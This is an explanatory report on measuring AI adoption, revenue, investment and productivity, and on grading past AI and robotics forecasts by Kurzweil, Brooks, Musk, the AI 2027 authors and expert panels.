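Logs show what a chat was about but little about the user's job. Bick and colleagues warn that classifying chats tends to put too many into generic activities shared by many occupations. For example, a request to improve an email could come from a lawyer, a nurse or a student. Logs also leave out people who do not use the product, so they cannot give an adoption rate.

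*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use at businesses on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Stevens argues that if businesses were delegating work to agents that run around the clock, token use would be spread more evenly over the week, with about 14% on each day. Card payments follow almost the same pattern as token use, with 6.5% on Sundays.

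This is good evidence against the idea that AI now writes most software while people are off work, but weaker evidence against delegation to agents during the working week. If an employee gives an agent a task on Tuesday morning and the agent works alone until the afternoon, all of its tokens count as weekday use. An agent that answers customers' questions will also be busiest when customers are most active. The Sunday share may have fallen partly because ordinary offices started using AI later than start-ups did.

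### Whether better models bring in more users

If better models drive adoption, use should grow faster after major releases. Ramp's index stalled in November 2025, and Ramp said that a large improvement in the models had driven the rise earlier that year but that its effect had since faded. Growth resumed after Claude Opus 4.5 was released late that month, and the index rose from 46.6% in December to 50.4% in March. The timing is consistent with better models driving adoption, but companies' new annual budgets could also have caused a rise in those months.

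The release of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 fits this pattern less well. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes its adoption as "mediocre" and reports that overall growth slowed in August. Some businesses had made cheaper models their default because those were good enough for most work. Once a model can do what a firm needs, a better one may give the firm little reason to use AI more.

Better models may also move customers between AI companies without bringing in many new customers. The FRED Blog notes that Anthropic's adoption accelerated sharply in early 2026, while OpenAI's had levelled off. By October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid any AI company, so at least half of those paid both.

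The clearest response to a better model comes from people who already use AI heavily. For example, commits by Claude Code users jumped after Opus 4.5 came out. A count of adopters would miss this increase because it doesn't measure how much each person uses AI.

### What fast adoption says about usefulness

Griliches could treat fast adoption as a sign of profit because farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year and could see the harvest. Trying a free chatbot takes only a few minutes, so its rapid spread is weaker evidence that it is valuable.

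Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) found that generative AI had spread as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster than the computer or the internet overall. According to current data from Harvard University's tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took. The comparison is uneven, though, because employers had to buy those computers, whereas most chatbot users already had a suitable device and an internet connection. Appel and colleagues also attribute AI's rapid adoption to existing digital infrastructure and to how easy it is to type or speak a request.

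AI has spread less where devices, internet connections and money are scarcer. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the Anthropic data, India used Claude about a quarter as much as expected for its working-age population, while Singapore used it more than four times as much as expected for its own.

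Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers gained $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, and that the median value per user had tripled in a year. This suggests that people value the tools more, even though the average saving in working time hardly changed. Much of that value may come from use outside work, or from better rather than faster results.

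Continued payment, like repeat orders for robots, is stronger evidence of usefulness than a first trial. Ramp's monthly index counts only businesses that paid that month, so its growth means that new and returning customers outnumber those who leave. Measuring how many stay would require following the same businesses over time. If those that began paying in 2024 were still paying in 2027, and using AI for a growing share of their work, that would be stronger evidence of its usefulness than a further rise of a few percentage points in adoption.

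## Revenue, investment and productivity statistics

AI companies' revenue measures how much customers pay for AI. Companies often report a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month.

### What customers pay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026) and about twelve times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026).

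OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, roughly double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it then leveled off at about $50 billion, and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

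| Company and period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | About 8.5-fold | 2.9 months |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | 45% | 5.6 months |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 14% | 5.3 months |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly doubled | About 7.5 months |
| OpenAI, end of September to end of November 2026 | None | |

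Anthropic's revenue is still growing very fast, but it now takes nearly twice as long to double as it did before. OpenAI's pause in growth is too short to show that its revenue has reached a limit, and some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic. Run rates are also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that earlier reports had overstated OpenAI's run rate by 40%.

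Together the two companies sell about $131 billion a year, or about 0.4% of US GDP. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling every five and a half months, it would match today's US GDP in about four years. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

Revenue also leaves out costs. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) states that the company told investors it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter. Adjusted figures exclude some costs, and 24/7 Wall St. gives an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. Future costs are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due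 by the end of 2030, or about $107 billion a year, which exceeds the company's $81 billion run-rate revenue.

Sales between companies that invest in each other also make revenue harder to interpret. Amazon and Alphabet hold stakes worth billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both sell computing to AI companies. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company gains $10 billion in revenue before any outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic's revenue is less affected because it comes from people and businesses that use Claude. But some of those businesses may be start-ups spending investors' money. Others resell Claude inside their own products, so adding up revenue across the industry would count some dollars twice.

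### What investment shows

Investment figures are larger still, but they reflect what companies expect to earn. A data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, whether or not its chips ever do useful work.

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. It uses the spending to estimate how large a productivity boom would justify it. This is a good way to find out what the firms believe, but they could be wrong, or building partly for fear of falling behind a rival. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the construction could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. Debt is financing a growing share of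 it, so lenders increasingly share the risk.

Building data centres raises GDP while it lasts, but by less than the spending suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He puts total spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP, and the model's estimate of the total effect on GDP is also about 0.3%.

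The stock market boom that came with the construction has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Including the boom raises the estimated effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers estimated unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The true effect could be larger, since Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses.

Both estimates cover only demand. In the model, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained if the construction stopped and the stock gains disappeared. A lasting benefit has to come from higher productivity, which Furman left out of the simulation. He sees signs of a small productivity gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

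### Output per hour

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the American nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%. Quarterly figures are noisy, so growth over longer periods is more reliable.

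| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak decade to about its long-run average. At 2.3% a year, output per hour doubles in about 30 years. Productivity in manufacturing, where robots should have the most effect, has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

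Economists disagree about how much of the recovery comes from AI. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford believes a productivity "liftoff" has begun. In the same article, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics points out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and concludes that AI is making a large contribution. But these industries also sell much of what companies are buying in the AI boom, so their results are weak evidence about productivity among AI's users.

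Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, though they expect large effects eventually.

In July the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported two further estimates. Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity is now about 5% higher than if it had kept growing at 1.5% a year, so his estimate would explain roughly a tenth of the difference. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD found that total factor productivity, the part of output that increases in labour and capital do not explain, had not driven growth in 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. He spoke before the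 strong third quarter, which may change the result for 2026.

The timing of productivity growth since 2019 supports the sceptics, because that period includes three years before ChatGPT existed and the disruption of the pandemic. AI could still explain some of the growth since 2024, but national figures cannot separate its effect from other causes.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that official statistics understate the benefits of a major new technology at first and overstate them later. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, applies their idea to AI.

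Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For one year, five of them stop producing and reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The firm has gained a better way of working, but this is not included in measured output. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs.

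Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and already gain a lot from it. He said most have not yet adopted it on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they employ people to experiment with it. Factories went through something similar when they were redesigned around electric motors.

The J-curve theory could be used to explain away any disappointing statistic, so its supporters need to specify how much investment is unrecorded and when the gains will appear. To hide one percentage point of growth each year, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP annually. After five years, firms would be spending 5% of GDP on unrecorded reorganisation, twice as much as on the data centre boom. Surveys of how employees spend their time should detect an effort that large. If they found only a small fraction of it, unrecorded investment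 could not explain why a boom was missing from the statistics.

Comparing firms would be a more direct test. Firms that started reorganising around AI early and have finished should produce more per hour worked than similar firms that waited. If those that finished by 2025 have no lead by 2028, that would count strongly against the theory. Brynjolfsson's claim that the United States has already entered the "harvest phase" is easier to test, because it implies that measured productivity will keep growing unusually fast over the next few years.

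### From time saved to national productivity

A simple calculation shows how large an effect to expect from today's use. If workers spend a share h of their hours using AI, and AI cuts the time those tasks take by a fraction r, then productivity rises by

h × r / (1 − r)

In Bick, Blandin and Deming's August 2026 survey, the share of work hours spent using AI (h) was 5.3%. If AI cuts the time a task takes by a quarter, work that now takes 5.3 hours out of every 100 would have taken about 7.1 hours without it. The same output would therefore have needed 101.8 hours instead of 100, a productivity gain of 1.8%.

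| Time saved on each task | Gain if 5.3% of hours involve AI | Gain if 20% of hours involve AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 20% |

A 1.8% gain spread over the period since ChatGPT's launch adds about half a percentage point a year. That would be a large contribution to the recovery, and several times Furman's estimate. The formula assumes that people spend all the time they save producing more, and that the tasks they speed up are as valuable as the rest of their work. But people spend some of the saved time on longer breaks or checking the AI's work, and some extra output waits for a slower stage, as in the software teams that could not review code fast enough.

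The gain is also a one-time increase. To keep raising growth, AI has to spread to more work or save more time on each task every year. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put the share of hours involving generative AI at 5.7% in mid-2025, so it has not risen since.

### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) asked what economic statistics should look like if AI were about to cause explosive growth, which he defined as more than 20% a year. At 20% a year, output would grow sixfold in a decade, and the same workforce would need 84% fewer hours to produce each unit.

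His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Output grows according to

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

Here K is the amount of capital, A is its quality, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. Explosive growth depends on how easily firms can replace labour with computing. Suppose computing becomes cheaper relative to labour. If firms then use much more of it, they spend a larger share on computing, and α rises towards 1. Growth then depends almost entirely on the input that improves fastest, and it accelerates because the economy also produces that input. If firms use only slightly more computing, α falls and labour limits growth, however good computers become.

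The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labor. If it is above 1, capital's share of income rises as computing gets cheaper, and if it is below 1, that share falls. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, economic growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years.

He also looked at what consumers buy. If they spent a growing share of their money on the goods that were getting cheaper fastest, the fast-improving industries would gradually dominate the economy. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, the share spent on such goods fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

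The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of his six tests on the production side and adds others. The table combines its July 2026 grades with newer official productivity figures.

| What explosive growth should produce | Result in 2017 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Stanford dropped it as too hard to measure |
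| Rising productivity growth | Failed | Back to its long-run average, with no break from recent levels |
| Rising capital share of income | Passed weakly | Passed, with labour's share at a record low |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Failed | Stanford dropped it because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Passed weakly | Passed for software and research, and weakly for computing equipment |
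| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, which would reveal unmeasured gains | Failed | Stanford has no regular data yet |

Nordhaus estimated that growth would pass 20% a year when capital received about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and he extended that trend to estimate that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Labour's share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3% for capital and other income. At the same rate, that remainder would reach 80% in about 2096, so nearly a decade of newer data barely changes his forecast.

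That forecast extends a straight line, although the theory predicts acceleration. In his model, with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows one-fifth as fast as effective capital per worker (the amount of capital times its quality). If effective capital per worker grew by 10% a year, capital's share of income would rise from 47.3% to 80% in about 78 years. At 50% a year, it would take about 18 years. The second case is extreme, since most capital is buildings and ordinary machines, but it shows how much the date depends on AI's future progress.

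The Stanford lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Of its twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of one and two give strong evidence. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. The lab compares each series with what would have been likely if its trend had stopped in 2010, so a series can earn a "strong" grade just by continuing to rise as it did before, as both of these have.

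Most of these indicators would move only after AI had changed the economy. Real interest rates could move sooner, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. The lab raised its grade for real interest rates from neutral in an earlier version to mild. But the data centre boom can also raise rates by adding to demand in an economy at full employment, so a rise is weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth. Fast productivity growth across industries that use AI but do not sell it would be much harder to explain in other ways.

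## The records of people who forecast AI and robotics

Interest rates are only indirect evidence of what investors expect, but forecasters state their expectations outright. Some have been forecasting long enough that we can compare their old forecasts with what happened. A good record is a reason to take a forecaster's view of the next decade seriously, but how strong a reason depends on who graded the forecasts and how hard the questions were.

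### How to grade a forecast

A forecast needs a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise, and "Robots will soon transform the home" has neither. A forecast also needs a probability, because someone who gives an event a 60% chance should not get the same credit or blame as someone who is certain of it.

The most common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For N yes-or-no questions it is

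B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* that superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. If we treat the forecast as a yes-or-no question and score it by squared error, where lower is better, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the specialists (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. A 50% guess would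 have scored 0.25.

One bad score proves little about a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Even 50 questions may be too few to show which of two forecasters is better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which, over 50 questions, a forecaster with noisy estimates has a 24% chance of beating one who knows the exact probabilities.

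Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts compares two contests for 2025. The participants' combined forecast scored 0.17 in one and about 0.07 in the other, mainly because the second had easier questions. A fairer test compares forecasters with a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue", on the same questions.

Many published records contain no probabilities. The annual State of AI Report, for example, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers cannot judge this 48% hit rate, which would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for unlikely ones.

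### Kurzweil's two sets of marks

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. He graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 in the essay *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which means he considered 86% entirely or essentially correct.

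Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 independently. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a little over 40% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019. This time only about a quarter were graded "true" or "weakly true", and more than half were graded "false", not counting those graded "weakly false".

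Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high mark, but much of the gap comes from ambiguous wording. He predicted, for example, that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. Such products existed in 2009, so a generous grader could call this correct, but a stricter one would take "commonly" to mean that many people wore them. Kurzweil often predicted a technology and its everyday use in the same sentence, and the technology tended to arrive first. The volunteers also split his text into more and smaller statements than he did, so the two percentages cover slightly different lists.

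Even the lower figure for 2009 is respectable for detailed predictions he made ten years ahead. The drop in accuracy for 2019 matters more to anyone relying on his later dates, because he made the 2019 predictions twenty years ahead.

### Brooks and "no earlier than"

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" (NET) a certain year, and a few also give a year by which the event will happen.

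A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every technology in 2018 would have an almost perfect record today and would have told us very little. Brooks's predictions deserve more credit, because prominent people were promising many of the same things for 2020 or soon after. His predictions with a "by" date are a harder test, and he has sometimes been too optimistic in them. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies offering them has not flown since June 2024 and the other paused its programme in January.

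In July 2026 Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, ruled on seven more predictions before their dates had arrived. Three of them say "NET 2028":

- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities
- a robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed
- a delivery robot that carries a package from the vehicle into the house

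The two robot predictions look likely to prove correct. Brooks knows of no demonstration that works repeatedly for even one of the elderly-care tasks, and a product would have to follow within 18 months.

Brooks's taxi call is less secure than he suggests. He expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of 2026 and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo already had commercial service in 15 cities by September, up from three at the start of 2025. If that number kept doubling every nine months or so, it would reach almost 50 at the end of 2027. If Waymo instead kept adding about seven cities a year, it would have only 24. Brooks will probably turn out to be right, but he did not need to decide early, and a forecaster who rules early on his own NET predictions can only rule in his own favour.

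Brooks's ruling on Waymo affects the record more. He argues that Waymo has not delivered the self-driving cars that companies were promising in 2018, because three groups of people still help. Passengers can call agents, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers come to shut doors left open. He relaxed his standard for the prediction about 50 cities and agreed to count services with remote helpers. But he still lists as open his prediction of "NET 2032" for a driverless taxi service with a free choice of stops, even within a restricted part of one major city.

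Most Waymo passengers in San Francisco would say that they already have this. If remote help disqualifies the service, Brooks's prediction may still come true. Otherwise, he was wrong by most of a decade on one of the most important items in his list. The result depends on a definition that he spelled out only after the service existed.

There is a case for Brooks's definition. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and many of them asked a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, takes this as evidence that the service still depends on having enough people on duty. Passengers also can't always choose where they stop, since a Waymo once left him somewhere other than his house. But California's filings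 show only about four remote interventions per 100 rides, and the helpers advise the car more than they drive it. For a passenger, or for a taxi driver worried about work, the service that Brooks expected no earlier than 2032 already exists.

Brooks says he was both right and wrong about language models. In 2018 he predicted that researchers would agree between 2023 and 2027 on the "next big thing" after deep learning, and that the key paper was already out. Large language models took that role in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from June 2017. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was lucky with the year. His prediction was so broad that many inventions could have fulfilled it, and it gave no indication that computers would soon be writing software.

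### Musk's deadlines

Musk gives dates and numbers, so his forecasts are much easier to grade. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) covers his robotaxi promises for 2025. The table adds some of his better-known earlier ones and his target for Optimus.

| When | What Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip that year |
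| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025 |
| January 2025 | Tesla would build several thousand Optimus robots in 2025 | It shipped a few hundred at most |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year | Service in Austin and San Francisco, with a person aboard to monitor the car |
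| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year | The same two |

The October forecast is the most informative because it looked only about two months ahead and concerned Musk's own company. A chief executive's deadline is partly meant to motivate staff and attract investors, so it may not be his true median estimate, which is a reason not to use such dates as forecasts. Adding a standard delay to them does not work either, since the million robotaxis are already six years late and nobody knows how much longer they will take.

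A technology that misses Musk's dates can still succeed later, so his missed dates are not a reason to dismiss everything he says. Brooks made no prediction about Falcon 9, the main rocket of Musk's company SpaceX, and says its growth surprised him. It flew 46 times in its first eight years, and eight years later its total had reached 582 launches. The total grew by about 37% a year, doubling roughly every two years, which is exceptionally fast for complicated hardware.

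### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent in 2027. The group included many numerical predictions that can be checked, and has since graded them itself.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the quantities it tracks had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted for twelve months after publication would take about eighteen and a half months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

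The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was well below the prediction, mostly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

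The result for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the group's own model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade for overall pace to between 70% and 90%. This grade is not comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had lowered the earlier grade. The group says its largest numerical error was in predicting public concern about AI. It also says the scenario's section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into one national effort, appears to be wrong.

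In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. Anthropic had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. Progress at the scenario's speed would mean an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is one working week, but that is for 50% success. If its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as was typical of models in 2025, it is roughly eight hours. That is almost four doublings short of 120 hours, or about 17 months if the horizon doubles every 130 days, though newer models may have closed some of the gap.

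Progress was roughly on pace with the scenario in 2025 and early 2026, but that is weak support for its ending. The early chapters follow trends that already existed, and many people who doubted the ending would have made similar forecasts for that period. The scenario reaches superintelligence only because progress speeds up enormously in 2027, and earlier results can't test that. The best early sign would be how much AI speeds up research, which the scenario put at 1.9 times by the end of 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution was about 1.7 times. That is close to the scenario, but METR's estimate has a wide margin of error.

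The group's own dates got later during 2025. Then, between January and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project. The project also lists a post of 10 November titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Good forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but a median that moves by more than a year within a few months is too imprecise to plan around.

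### Panels of experts and forecasters

Panels of forecasters reduce the influence of any one person's luck or hopes. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On four questions about AI, both groups had given low odds to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
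|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters made the opposite mistake with climate technology, overestimating its progress. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 from the specialists and $4.50 from the superforecasters.

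Over all 38 questions, the typical forecaster in either group was no more accurate than either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extrapolate the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

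The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

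The experts' figure is almost exactly what METR's long-run doubling time of seven months predicts, so the panel followed the older trend. The faster trend since 2023, with a doubling time of about 130 days, would have given nearly six hours. The experts also expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If the rough estimate of eight hours for GPT-6 Astra is right, AI reached it in 2026.

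Mathematics surprised the panel too. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records answers from 277 experts. Their median was 60% by 2040, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and 20% by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the list, with AI in November 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd had given a 38% chance in November 2025 that AI would solve the next such problem, on a question by isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

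People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
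| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

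Some of the starting points were out of date. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the combined revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Starting from the correct figure would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

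### A forecast overtaken two years early

Another underestimate from 2026 concerns how much AI models can do without writing out their reasoning. Models usually work through hard problems in text before answering, which also lets people check what they are doing. Researchers measure what a model can do without this text by its 50% time horizon when it must answer immediately. This was about 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028.

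In September 2026, a rough estimate put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves little to fit a curve to. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all. This gives a horizon of about 19 minutes. The horizon is 2.5 hours without the imaginary benchmarks, and about 9 minutes if the benchmarks that the model had mastered are left out. The choice of method changes the result more than fifteenfold, but every version is above 7 minutes.

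Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too low, and guessed more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week falls between the two estimates, near the top of her original range.

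### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate use?

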